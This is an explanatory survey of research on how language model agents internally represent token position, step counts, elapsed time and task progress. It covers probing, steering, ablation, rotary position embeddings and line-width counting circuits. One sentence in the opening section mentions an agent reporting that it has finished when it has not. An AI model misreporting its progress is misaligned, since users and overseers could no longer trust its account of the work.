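# How language model agents internally track elapsed time and progress through long tasks

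## What an agent could be tracking, and how researchers look for it

A language model agent is a language model that works on a task in a loop, repeatedly choosing an action, such as running a command or editing a file, and receiving the result. One attempt may last hundreds of rounds, so the agent does better if it can track how much time has passed and how much of the task is done. Otherwise it may use most of its budget on the first of five jobs, treat an hour-old price as current, or report that it has finished when it has not.

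Researchers looking for signs of elapsed time and progress inside models have found signals that change steadily during a task. But almost everything else changes steadily too, because the text gets longer, time passes and the budget shrinks whether or not the agent achieves anything. Researchers therefore have to check whether each signal reflects progress or something correlated with it, such as the length of the text or the difficulty of the task.

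### The loop and the model inside it

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that runs Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model, called the harness, assembles a prompt from instructions, tool descriptions and the user's request. It converts this text into tokens, integers that stand for pieces of text, and the model generates more tokens one at a time. The new tokens form either a final answer or a request to use a tool. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model writes a message without a tool request.

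One attempt at one task, from the first prompt to the stop, is a run. One round, made of the model's output and the result that comes back, is a step. A turn is a single message, whether the user, the model or a tool produced it. (Usage varies here: Bolin calls everything between a user's request and the agent's answer one turn.)

The prompt grows with every step, but it must fit within the model's context window, the maximum number of tokens the model can handle at once, including its own output. Anthropic's *Context windows* gives one million tokens for the company's newer models and 200,000 for the rest. When a conversation passes a set threshold, Codex compacts it by replacing the history with a much shorter substitute. Codex also resends the conversation with every request, so the model starts each call from the prompt alone. No clock or counter runs inside the model between calls, so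 the model must get any information about the run so far from the prompt, either directly or by inference.

The model works this out in layers. For every token it holds a vector, a long list of numbers, and each layer reads the vector and adds something to it. The vector for a given token after a given layer is called a hidden state. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes each layer as having two parts. Attention carries information from one token to another, and a small network transforms each token's vector on its own. Counting steps would require attention, because the evidence for the count is spread across the whole context.

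### Six quantities in one run

In a hypothetical run, a user asks a coding agent to make five fixes in a program and allows it 100,000 tokens. In its fortieth step, the agent has used 60,000 tokens, 25 minutes have passed, and three of the five fixes work. Real runs are of a similar size. In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) collected 22,714 runs by coding agents built on two open models. The median run had 52 steps and about 36,000 tokens.

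At this moment the agent could be tracking any of the following:

- Token position: how many tokens precede the current one in the context.
- Step or turn count: how many rounds, or how many messages, the run has had.
- Trace position: what fraction of its current reasoning trace, the text in which it thinks before acting, the model has written.
- Clock time: how long the run has taken in the world, in seconds or hours.
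- Remaining budget: how much of its allowance the agent has left.
- Task progress: how much of what the task requires the agent has achieved.

In a smooth run these change together, so experiments on smooth runs alone could not tell them apart. Three events in the invented run make them diverge. In steps 21 to 30 the agent rereads files it has already read and learns nothing. In step 31 it runs the program's full test suite, which takes 15 minutes and prints one line. After step 40 the harness compacts the context from 60,000 tokens to 5,000.

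| Quantity | In step 40 | Ten wasted steps | 15-minute test run | Compaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token position | 60,000 | +12,000 | +100 | falls to 5,000 |
| Step count (turn count) | 40 (80) | +10 (+20) | +1 (+2) | no change |
| Trace position | 0.25 | goes from 0 to 1 ten times | goes from 0 to 1 once | no value |
| Clock time | 25 minutes | +2 minutes | +15 minutes | + a few seconds |
| Remaining budget | 40,000 tokens | −12,000 | −100 | little change |
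| Task progress | 3 of 5 fixes | no change | no change | no change |

More than half of the elapsed time went into a step that added almost nothing to the text, and a fifth of the tokens produced no progress. Compaction moves the token position backwards but does not restore the budget already spent. Under Anthropic's *Task budgets*, too, tokens already used still count after the company's servers compact the history partway through a task. The step count also remains 40, but the model can no longer find it by counting, because compaction has removed the steps from its context.

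Trace position cannot be known until the trace ends. Suppose the model has written 300 tokens of reasoning in step 40. Its position is 0.25 if the trace ends at 1,200 tokens and 0.75 if it ends at 400. *Overclocking LLM Reasoning* (Eisenstadt, Zimerman and Wolf, 2025) labels the j-th token of a completed N-token trace with j/N. This label also rises with plain token position, which is a confound for anything that learns from it. The same problem arises for whole runs, since a monitor watching a live agent does not know how long the run will be. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) therefore takes its measurements after a fixed number of turns rather than at fractions of the finished run.

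Task progress is the hardest of the six to measure. "Three of five" equals 60 percent only if the fixes count equally, and the last two may take longer than the first three. Progress can also go down, as when an edit breaks an earlier fix. Silva and colleagues handle this by testing the program after every edit. They record, among other things, whether fewer tests fail than at the start and whether any test that used to pass now fails.

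### What the model can read and what it must work out

Any of these quantities can appear as text in the model's context. Codex gives its model a tool for writing and updating a plan, a to-do list that stays in the context. Anthropic's task budgets add a countdown. In Anthropic's example, an agent starts with 100,000 tokens and uses 5,000 on its first thoughts and tool request, which leaves about 95,000. A tool result of 2,800 tokens and another 4,000 tokens of output bring the countdown to about 88,200. For clock time, *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) puts a timestamp at the start of every message.

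A model may not act sensibly on a timestamp even when it can see one. Cheng and colleagues tested whether models would fetch information again when people thought it had gone stale. The models scored about 50 percent without timestamps, which is what guessing would score, and none scored above 65 percent with them.

An agent may also be able to look up the time. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (2026) tested agents that resumed a conversation after a break. Four models that showed their reasoning called a clock tool in 157 of 168 responses when the prompt left out the date, and in 30 of 168 when the prompt supplied it.

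If a number is neither in the context nor available through a tool, the model has to compute it or do without. It can in principle compute token position and step count from the text itself, and task progress with more effort, since the text includes the edits and test results. But the text may not show how much clock time has passed. The invented test run lasts 15 minutes, but unless its one line of output includes the duration, nothing in the context distinguishes it from a two-second run. The model could at best guess from what it has learned about how long test suites take.

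If a budget notice reads "40,000 tokens left" and researchers then find the number 40,000 in the model's hidden states, the model may have copied it from the notice. To show that the model keeps its own count, researchers have to remove the notice.

### Probes

The standard instrument for finding a quantity in hidden states is a linear probe. It computes

ŷ = g(w · h + b)

where h is a hidden state, w is a list of weights with one entry for each number in h, and b is a constant. For a quantity such as the fraction of fixes made, g does nothing and ŷ is the estimate itself. For a yes-or-no property, g turns the sum into a probability. To train the probe, researchers collect many hidden states for which they know the right answer and adjust w and b until the errors are as small as possible. The model itself does not change. In the invented run one might take the hidden state at the end of every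 step, label it 0.2 after the first fix and 0.4 after the second, do the same for several hundred other runs, and then see how well the probe does on runs it has not met.

Probes for yes-or-no outcomes usually get an AUROC as their score (some authors write AUC). Suppose a probe rates four runs for their risk of failure. Two of them go on to fail, and their ratings were 0.9 and 0.4. The two that succeed had ratings of 0.6 and 0.2. There are four ways to pair a failed run with a successful one:

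- 0.9 against 0.6: the failed run has the higher rating.
- 0.9 against 0.2: the failed run has the higher rating.
- 0.4 against 0.6: the successful run has the higher rating.
- 0.4 against 0.2: the failed run has the higher rating.

The probe orders three of the four pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75. A tie counts as half a correct pair. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Halving all four ratings would not change the score, because only their order matters. You also can't tell from the score whether the pairs compare runs of the same task or of different tasks, which matters when a probe has to monitor a running agent.

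A good score can come about for uninteresting reasons, and researchers use several checks to rule these out.

The most basic check is to test the probe on tasks that were not used to train it. Silva and colleagues let each agent attempt a task up to ten times, and they put all attempts at one task in either the training set or the test set. If the attempts were divided between the two, the probe could learn to recognise the task and predict its usual outcome.

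Another check is to shuffle the labels. A probe with thousands of weights can fit a lot of noise, so researchers retrain it on shuffled labels to see how well it scores when there is no real pattern to find. Silva and colleagues' probes for whether the current program passes all its tests reach an AUROC of up to 0.83, while probes trained on shuffled labels fall to 0.50, which is chance. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a stricter version for studying grammar. It gives each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears, so a probe can score well only by learning the pattern itself. A probe's selectivity is its score on the real task minus its score on this control task.

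The same idea applies to position, the obvious confound here. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes that sort hidden states from a chain of reasoning into two outcomes, recovered and failed. One of its controls shuffles the real labels only among states at the same position in the chain. This preserves each position's success rate, so a probe that detects only position would do as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones. All 50 probes at the layers tested did better on the real labels, by an average AUROC difference of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other, so they were detecting something besides position.

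The most direct check on a probe for progress is to compare it with a simple baseline. In the invented run, multiplying the step number by 0.015 gives the correct value of 0.6 at step 40 without using any hidden state. A probe has to beat rules like this one. In *Plans Fade Fast*, Mehta and Datta (2026) measured how much an agent's hidden state changes when its earlier plan is missing from the context, and trained a probe to predict the size of that change. On household tasks that were not in its training data, the probe accounted for 85 percent of the variation, while a formula using only the number of steps since the plan accounted for 58 percent. The probe did add something, but Mehta and Datta call the result exploratory because they had picked the layer using all of their data. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues similarly compare their probes with a baseline that uses only token position,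 its logarithm and the number of model turns.

Events like the ten wasted steps are especially useful for such comparisons. The rule above gives 0.30 at step 20 and 0.45 at step 30. If two fixes are complete by step 20, true progress stays at 0.4 over those steps, and the output of a probe that reads task progress should stay flat.

### Whether the model uses what a probe finds

Even a probe that passes all these checks shows only that the information is present. Barez and colleagues explain that the probe may respond to something that accompanies the quantity in the data, or that the quantity may be left over from earlier processing and unused by later layers. At step 40, for example, a probe might correctly read the step count from the hidden state while the model picks its next action from the latest test output alone. Silva and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own results,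 writing that "decodability is not causality." A failed probe doesn't prove that the quantity is absent either, since the model may encode it in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

To find out about use, researchers have to interfere. In steering, they add a vector v to the hidden state while the model is running:

h′ = h + αv

Researchers can add a vector, multiplied by a number α that sets the strength, to the model's hidden states. The vector can be the probe's own weights or the difference between the average hidden states in two conditions, such as early and late in a task. Eisenstadt and colleagues add a multiple of the weights that predict trace position. This necessarily raises the probe's estimate, by α times the squared length of the weight vector, so the increase is uninformative. A change in what the model then writes, particularly if it ends its reasoning sooner, is evidence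 that the direction influences behaviour. It is weaker evidence that the model normally uses this direction to track its progress because, as Barez and colleagues note, adding a vector can disturb several features at once or act through a mechanism the model does not ordinarily use.

Ablation goes the other way and removes information. The usual formula deletes from h whatever lies along the probe's weights w:

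h′ = h − ((h · w) / ‖w‖²) w

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that neither a drop in performance nor a lack of change after deleting what a probe reads establishes whether the agent needed the quantity. Suppose two entries in a hidden state both hold the value y, and a probe uses the first. Deleting that entry stops the probe from reading y, but a new probe can read it from the second. Jiang trained new probes after such deletions in small models that track simple running totals, and in 58 of 60 cases accuracy returned to within 0.02 of its original level.

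Jiang addresses this by deleting one direction after another until no linear probe does better than chance, then comparing the loss of accuracy with the loss from deleting the same number of random directions. Two pretrained models lost 71 and 89 percent of their accuracy under this procedure, compared with less than 3 percent for random directions. The method removes only what a linear probe can find, so a model that stores its progress nonlinearly would keep that information.

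## Position in the token sequence

Token position can confound a progress probe. The severity depends on how precisely the model's hidden states encode position, and on whether they still do so after tens of thousands of tokens.

Transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, need some mechanism for tracking token order. Attention compares tokens by their content, so without such a mechanism, reordering the earlier tokens would not affect the comparison. GPT-3 and other older models add a vector to each token before the first layer, with a different vector for each position. A probe that finds token position in such a model is therefore detecting information that the designers supplied. Most newer models supply only the distances between tokens.

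### Rotary position embeddings

Attention computes a vector called a query for the current token, and vectors called a key and a value for that token and every earlier one. The dot product of the query with each key gives a score. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the values. Each layer does this several times in parallel, in units called heads.

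Lévy, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *RoPE is Dead, Long Live RoPE*, describe rotary position embedding, or RoPE, as the default in modern language models. It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates that point around the origin. At position m the angle is mθ, where θ is a fixed speed for that pair. If R(φ) stands for a rotation by the angle φ, one pair contributes this much to the score between a query q at position m and a key k at position n:

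(R(mθ)q) · (R(nθ)k) = q · (R((n − m)θ)k)

The two sides are equal because rotating both points by the same angle leaves their dot product unchanged. Rotating both back by mθ undoes q's rotation and leaves k rotated by (n − m)θ, so only the difference between the positions remains. With θ = 0.01 radians, a query at position 50 rotates by 0.50 and a key at position 47 by 0.47. At positions 1,050 and 1,047, the angles are 10.50 and 10.47. The difference is 0.03 in both cases, so the rotation has the same effect on the score.

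The pairs rotate at different speeds. In a head with 128 numbers per query and the usual settings, the fastest pair completes a turn in about six tokens and the slowest in about 54,000.

A rotated query alone does depend on its position m, because the absolute angle cancels only in the dot product, as *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026) points out. But RoPE rotates only the queries and keys, which the model uses to compute attention weights. It does not rotate the values, which carry information into the next layer, so the design does not write a token's position into its hidden state.

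### How absolute position arises anyway

Language models have a causal mask, which prevents each token from attending to later ones, so the t-th token can attend to t tokens, including itself. Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023) proved in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* that this is enough for a model with no position encoding to recover position.

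Their construction needs one head and a special marker as the first token:

1. Choose the weights so that every token has the same key. Every score is then the same number s.
2. Softmax divides e^s by the sum of t copies of e^s, so each of the t tokens gets a weight of 1/t.
3. Choose the weights so that the marker's value is 1 and every other token's value is 0.
4. The output is 1/t × 1 plus t − 1 terms that equal zero, which is 1/t.

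The small network in the same layer can then convert 1/t into t. However, the theorem assumes exact arithmetic, and the difference between consecutive values of 1/t shrinks quickly, from about 0.009 between t = 10 and t = 11 to about 0.00000001 between t = 10,000 and t = 10,001.

If the rest of the network can read this output only to within 0.0001, the error is about one token at position 100 and about 100 tokens at position 1,000. At position 10,000 the output is itself 0.0001, so the reading is compatible with any position from 5,000 upwards. A head like this would give precise positions early in a text and very rough ones later.

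The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Earlier experiments had suggested that training finds a similar solution. Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters without position encodings. The largest predicted text almost as well as a counterpart with learned position vectors, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 13.10 compared with 13.05.

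They then trained a probe at each layer to identify a token's position, from 0 to 1,023. The first layer's probe did no better than guessing. Probes began to succeed within four layers, and by the middle of the network they were about as accurate as those on the counterpart. Much of the information was lost in the final layers. Probes were more accurate near the start of a text, as expected from a signal like 1/t.

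Haviv and colleagues also trained models that attend in both directions, and so have no causal mask. Leaving out position encodings raised these models' perplexity from about 4 to 147, which supports the mask as the source of position information in causal models. When they shuffled the text before a chosen token, the causal model's average loss on that token rose from about 4 to about 11. The model therefore depends on word order, but shuffling also destroys phrases and sentences, so the result is weak evidence on whether the model uses the absolute count of tokens.

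Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, propose that a model could recover positions from the similarity between hidden states, without computing 1/t. Neighbouring tokens average over almost the same earlier tokens, so their hidden states resemble each other more than those of distant tokens do. In most of the small models they tested, with inputs of 32 tokens or fewer, this ordering held in more than 80 percent of comparisons after one layer, even before training. This signal should also get coarser with length, since one more token barely changes an average over 10,000.

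### Two sources of position in rotary models

Models with RoPE also have a causal mask, and the two interact. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Behind RoPE*, averaged the attention scores of Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-4 and Qwen3-8B over 1,000 texts of 1,024 tokens each. From the second layer on, pairs of tokens at the same distance had different average scores, which would not happen if only distance mattered. The deviations ranged from about −1 to 1, while scores typically range from −10 to 10.

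Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, measured this effect in small open models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, using 64 Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens. For each head they fitted two regressions to the scores of 4,000 token pairs. One had a separate free parameter for every distance, so it captured everything that distance alone can explain. The other also included the absolute positions of the two tokens. They define the leakage of absolute position as the difference in the share of variation explained:

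ΔR² = R²(distance and positions) − R²(distance only)

The leakage was small for the average head, between 0.014 and 0.018 depending on the model. The most affected head reached 0.05 in Llama, 0.11 in Qwen and 0.24 in Mistral. Random tokens gave about the same average as natural text in Llama, so the leakage doesn't depend on what the text is about.

Ruscio and colleagues trace attention's dependence on absolute position to two sources. The first is the causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The sum in the softmax denominator therefore gains one term at each position, so the attention weights would depend on absolute position even if every score depended only on distance. The second is the hidden state, which can carry position information from earlier layers into the queries and keys.

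To separate the mask's contribution from that of the hidden states, the researchers removed the mask from the trained models and measured the leakage again. 35 percent of it remained in Llama-3.2-3B, 12 percent in Mistral and 9 percent in Qwen. They attribute this remainder to the hidden states and the rest to the mask. Switching off RoPE's rotation multiplied the leakage by 2.1 to 3.2, so rotation seems to obscure absolute position that is already in the hidden states.

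The exact split is uncertain. For the first five positions, 51 percent of Mistral's leakage remained without the mask, compared with 12 percent overall. The models were also trained with the mask, so removing it puts them in conditions that were absent from training. Finally, the regressions use the raw scores that a layer computes before softmax. The mask can affect these scores only through the hidden states from earlier layers, so the two sources are not fully separate.

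Part of the hidden-state component comes from the first token. This token can attend only to itself, so its hidden state at every layer depends only on its own identity. Llama and Mistral always place the same marker there, and its hidden states were identical across eight different prompts. Many heads attend heavily to this token, which researchers call an attention sink, so later tokens have a fixed reference point. When Ruscio and colleagues replaced the marker's initial vector with a random token's in Llama-3.2-3B, the hidden-state component at the first five positions fell by 40 percent. They did not identify the source of the other 60 percent.

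Deleting the direction in the hidden states from which a linear probe best predicts position reduced the leakage by only 3 percent, while switching off 52 random attention heads reduced it by 17 percent. That direction is evidently not the main route by which position affects attention.

Most of the leakage occurs at the very start of a text:

| Position of the query token | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B | Qwen-2.5-3B |
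|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 0.296 | 0.313 | 0.254 |
| 5–11 | 0.080 | 0.070 | 0.065 |
| 12–24 | 0.032 | 0.036 | 0.027 |
| 25–49 | 0.016 | 0.017 | 0.016 |
| 50–99 | 0.011 | 0.012 | 0.011 |
| 100–199 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| 200–255 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.003 |

After about 25 tokens, little remains. The causal mask helps explain this, since adding one term to a sum of five terms changes it much more than adding one to a sum of 200.

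### Contexts of 100,000 tokens

An agent passes its 25th token before it finishes reading its instructions. In a smaller Llama model, Ruscio and colleagues also varied the length of the text and found that average leakage stayed flat up to about 80 tokens, then fell roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of length. Their longest text had 768 tokens. If the same curve continued to 100,000 tokens, leakage there would be about 8 percent of its value at 768, but that length is far beyond the range they tested.

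Even if leakage fades like 1/t, the model could still track its position, because leakage concerns attention scores and a hidden state could contain position without affecting them much. The measure may also largely miss another source of position information. A token's distance from the first token is its absolute position, so a head that attends to the first token could use RoPE's distances as a position signal. This signal need not fade like 1/t. With a setting that Lévy and colleagues describe as common for long contexts, the slowest-rotating pair of dimensions takes about 2.6 million tokens to complete a turn. Relative to the first token, it has turned by about 0.12 radians at position 50,000 and 0.25 at position 100,000. None of these experiments tests whether trained models use this signal.

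However, if a slow pair doesn't complete a turn within the longest training text, a longer text produces angles the model has never encountered. Lévy and colleagues trained models with one billion parameters on 4,096 tokens and tested them at positions 8,000 to 16,000. Perplexity rose above 450 with this slower version of RoPE but stayed near 19 in a model whose slow pairs did not rotate. *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* (2026) attributes such failures to the attention sink on the first token, which is also the reference point that would make distance usable as position. Developers of long-context models train them on longer texts to avoid these failures.

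Most of the direct evidence that hidden states encode position comes from texts of about 1,000 tokens. *Mitigate Position Bias in Large Language Models via Scaling a Single Dimension* (2024) found individual entries of the hidden state that change steadily with position across random strings of length 1,000. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) used sparse autoencoders, which break hidden states into simpler components, on texts of 1,024 tokens. Some components tracked the distance from the start of the text, and others the distance from the start of the current paragraph or sentence. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) plotted the hidden states of a Llama model and found that the first positions formed a long tail and later ones a dense cloud, which is consistent with a position signal that is more precise early in the text.

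For longer contexts, the evidence is mainly behavioural. *Context Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which three models estimated the number of tokens in their prompts. As the prompts got longer, the models tended to repeat certain values, such as 6,200 or 9,800. GPT-5.4 came closest, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to guess too low. Hints giving the token count improved the estimates, especially when they were placed near the question.

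*LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers* (2026) ran a similar test on 29 transcripts of real agent runs, cut to at most 100,000 tokens, with every notice that mentioned token counts or budgets removed. The models' estimates of transcript length were poorly calibrated, but showing them the true figures corrected this.

These results show that models report their position badly, but a model may still hold a usable signal that it has never learned to turn into a number. Researchers who monitor agents have found that hidden states strongly encode trajectory length. Even a rough signal would be enough to mislead a progress probe, because an error of 3,000 tokens matters little when telling 20 percent of a 100,000-token run from 60 percent.

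### When the harness shortens the context

All of these mechanisms measure position in the current prompt. After compaction, token numbering restarts with the shortened prompt. In the invented run, a perfect probe for token position would drop from 60,000 to about 5,000, a value the run first passed within its first few steps. The 1/t signal would jump up, and any signal based on distance from the first token would shrink.

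A harness can instead delete only selected passages, such as old tool results. If it removed the 12,000 tokens from the ten wasted steps, every token before them would keep its position, and every token after them would move 12,000 positions closer to the first token.

This assumes that the software renumbers the tokens correctly. To save computation, servers often store the keys and values of text they have already processed. *Position Encoding in Transformers* warns that reusing this cache, or keeping only a sliding window of recent text, can misalign position numbers without a visible error. Suppose a server deletes those 12,000 tokens but keeps the stored keys of the later text, already rotated for their old positions. If it numbers the next token by the new length, that token gets position 48,000, while the token before it still has a key for position 60,000. Attention would then treat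 the earlier token as if it came 12,000 tokens later.

Correct compaction, like the ten wasted steps, can test a progress probe. If the summary mentions the three working fixes, a probe that reads task progress should still output about 0.6, while a probe that has learned token position should output a lower value than before.

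## Counting characters, items and turns

Token position only grows within a prompt, so it is hard to separate from other quantities that also grow. The number of characters in the current line resets to zero at every line break, so it is much easier to study, and it is the internal count that researchers understand best. They have little evidence on larger units, such as an agent's turns and steps.

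### How Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines

Emails, court rulings and source code often have a maximum line width. To continue such a text, a model has to predict a newline whenever the next word would not fit. Its input includes neither the page layout nor the number of characters in each token. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) worked out how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They replaced the line breaks in a collection of prose with new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line of a text, the model predicted the newlines with high probability at every width.

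Suppose the line width is 40 characters, the current line has 35, and the next word has seven letters. With the space before it, the word would bring the line to 43 characters, so the model should predict a newline. To predict this, it has to combine four numbers: 35 characters used, a width of 40, 5 characters remaining, and 8 characters for the next word and its space.

The model first estimates the 35, the number of characters so far on the line. The initial vector for each token encodes roughly how many characters the token has. Attention heads in the first layer combine these lengths with the distance from the last newline. For the first few tokens of a line, each head attends only to the newline. After that, it gradually spreads its attention over the recent tokens, so the attention left on the newline indicates how far into the line the model is. The head's output amounts to a token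 count multiplied by the average token length (about four characters), adjusted when the recent tokens are longer or shorter than average.

An idealised head might attend only to the newline for four tokens, then move its attention away evenly over the next eight. Its output would represent 4 × 4 = 16 characters at the start of the line and 12 × 4 = 48 from the twelfth token on. At the ninth token, five eighths of the attention has moved, so the output would represent 16 + 5/8 × 32 = 36 characters. If the nine tokens are slightly shorter than average, the correction lowers this to 35.

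This head would not be useful after the twelfth token, but other heads cover other ranges, and the model adds their outputs. Five heads in the first layer predict the character count with an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.93, and eleven heads in the first two layers reach 0.97. The character count is therefore largely a token count that restarts at each newline and is corrected for token length.

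A linear probe predicts the character count from the hidden states after layer 1, counting layers from 0, with an R² of 0.985. But when Gurnee and colleagues averaged the hidden states for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve rather than a straight line, and six dimensions captured 95 percent of the variation among them. They also broke the hidden states into simpler components and found ten that each respond to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, with the ranges getting wider as the count rises. Probes that had to pick one of the 150 counts had a typical error of five characters.

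Unlike a straight line, the curve keeps neighbouring counts apart without very long vectors for the high ones and lets the model compare two counts by rotating one of them. The model stores the width of each finished line at the newline that ends it. Attention heads that Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads compare that width with the current count.

To see how rotation helps, suppose the counts lie on a circle, with 150 characters to a full turn, or 2.4 degrees each. The width of 40 is at 96 degrees and the count of 35 at 84. A head that rotates the count forward by 12 degrees aligns the two, and their dot product reaches its maximum of 1. The same head would respond just as strongly to a count of 145 in a text of width 150, where five characters also remain. If the counts lay on a straight line, the dot product would multiply the numbers, giving 35 × 40 = 1,400 for the nearly full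 line of text and 35 × 150 = 5,250 for one with 115 characters to spare, so no threshold could mark the end of a line of text.

A simple circle would make nearby counts hard to distinguish, because the dot product is still 0.98 with ten characters remaining instead of five. The extra bends in the real curve make them easier to tell apart. The model also uses several boundary heads, usually in sets of about three, which rotate the count by different amounts. One of the heads that Gurnee and colleagues examined has similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters remaining. Its output alone would not show whether the next word in this example fits, because the word fits into 17 characters but not into 5. The sum of the three heads' outputs distinguishes the two cases.

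Meanwhile, other parts of the network predict the next word. About 90 percent of the way through the layers, the model represents the characters remaining and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions. It can then use them as coordinates, with a straight boundary separating words that fit from words that do not. The example is at (5, 8), on the newline side. A three-letter word would be at (5, 4), where the model should write the word. On real text, a boundary of this kind predicted whether a newline came next with an AUROC of 0.91. Some errors occurred because the model expected a different word.

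Gurnee and colleagues leave open how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines into one limit and how it handles words of more than one token.

### Changing the count

Because the count restarts at every newline, token position cannot explain these results. Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the count. One prompt had a limit of 50 characters per line and ended with "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42 characters. Adding "aluminum" would bring the line to 51, so the model predicts a newline. In a matching prompt about element 50, adding "tin" would bring the line to only 46.

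They then replaced the part of the hidden state that encodes 42 with the average for some other count c:

h′ = h − μ₄₂ + μ_c

Here μ₄₂ and μ_c are the average hidden states for the two counts. Making this change at the last two words, in three early layers and within the six dimensions of the curve, was enough to change where the model broke the line. Deleting the main dimensions of the curve made predictions much worse where a newline came next and had little effect elsewhere. These interventions give stronger evidence than a probe can, because setting the count to a particular value has the effect the proposed mechanism predicts.

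Knowing the mechanism also lets researchers predict mistakes. Some of the counting heads attend to the string "@@" as well as to newlines. Programmers' tools use this string as a delimiter in lists of changes to a file, where it can make sense to start counting from it. When Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the length of the line, these heads attended to it and the model no longer reliably predicted the newline. The researchers call such strings visual illusions, after drawings that make a line look longer or shorter than it is.

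The researchers tried 180 two-character strings in the same place. The model had originally given the newline a probability of 0.79, and the newline remained its top prediction with most strings. A few strings disrupted the prediction badly, mostly delimiters or strings from code, such as ">>", "}}" and "||". Strings that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to disrupt the prediction more. "@@" also misled the model when they asked it directly which of two lines was shorter.

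### Counters in open models

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a closed model, so outside researchers cannot inspect it. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated parts of the study on open models, using 1,000 documents wrapped at 150 characters.

| Model | Newlines predicted correctly | Best probe R² | Layer of best probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 0.868 | 11 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 0.852 | 5 |
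| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 0.724 | 6 |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 0.744 | 3 |
| GPT-2 family (one model probed) | 12.3–19.7% | 0.363 | 6 |

Model size alone does not explain which models can do the task. The largest GPT-2 model gets 19.7 percent of newlines right, far below the smaller Pythia-410m. T-Tech suspects that the training data matters more, particularly how much wrapped text it contains. Having a count that a probe can read isn't sufficient either, since the two Pythia models have almost equal probe scores but one is much better at breaking lines.

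The open models also represent the count on an ordered curve, but the details differ from the original result. The best probe was never in the first two layers, and most models needed only three dimensions, compared with six for Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the stronger models, the curve completes one turn in about 155 characters. This is close to the width of the test lines, so the curve's shape may partly reflect the range of counts tested.

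The difference in layers may also come partly from T-Tech's use of a single line width. With that width fixed, the characters used and the characters remaining always add up to about 150, so a probe trained on such text cannot separate the two. Gurnee and colleagues varied the width and found that the model computes the characters remaining only after it has counted the characters used. T-Tech's later peaks could therefore partly reflect the characters remaining.

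T-Tech did not intervene on the models, but Todd, Haklay and colleagues intervened on Llama-3.1-8B in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026). They found a helix in layer 5, in which two dimensions rotate as the count grows and a third rises steadily. Consistent with the original study, deleting these three dimensions made the model much less accurate at placing line breaks, while deleting three random dimensions had almost no effect.

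The unmodified model missed the right place for a line break by 13.5 characters on average. Ordinary training on the task reduced this error to 4.6 characters, and training that only pulled the hidden states towards a perfect helix, without scoring the model's predictions, reduced it to 7.3. But when the researchers copied the improved helix back into the original model, the error fell only to 12.9. The model needs the helix to break lines, but most of the improvement came from changes elsewhere in the network.

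The same kind of mechanism appears in tasks unrelated to line width. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct for sentences of a set length, such as a ten-word sentence ending in "telescope". The lengths were almost always exact up to ten words, and the median error was still under four words at a target of 24. Three attention heads in layer 18 read the target length from the prompt. One responds most strongly early in the sentence, one in the middle and one just before the end.

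The model can also infer the target length from earlier strings. Dunefsky and colleagues gave it two random strings of equal length, for example 40 characters, and let it continue a third. When they replaced the hidden states at the ends of the first two strings with those from a prompt with shorter strings, the model predicted that the third string would end at about the shorter length. The heads align the current position with the target length, just as the boundary heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku align count and width.

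To find other uses, the researchers built probes from the outputs of these heads and ran them on ordinary text. The probes responded near the ends of tweets, DNA sequences, table cells and lines of haiku. The researchers picked these examples by hand, so they show a range of uses but not how common each one is. All involve a short stretch of text whose length is given or easy to infer. An agent fixing a program usually has no such target length.

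In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, Chaudhari followed such a counter through training. A small transformer learned where to put line breaks in synthetic text with a fixed line width. Its performance improved suddenly at about the time its hidden states began to represent the character count along an ordered curve. Deleting the curve's dimensions had no effect early in training but increasingly hurt performance as the curve approached its final shape.

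### Limits on exact counting

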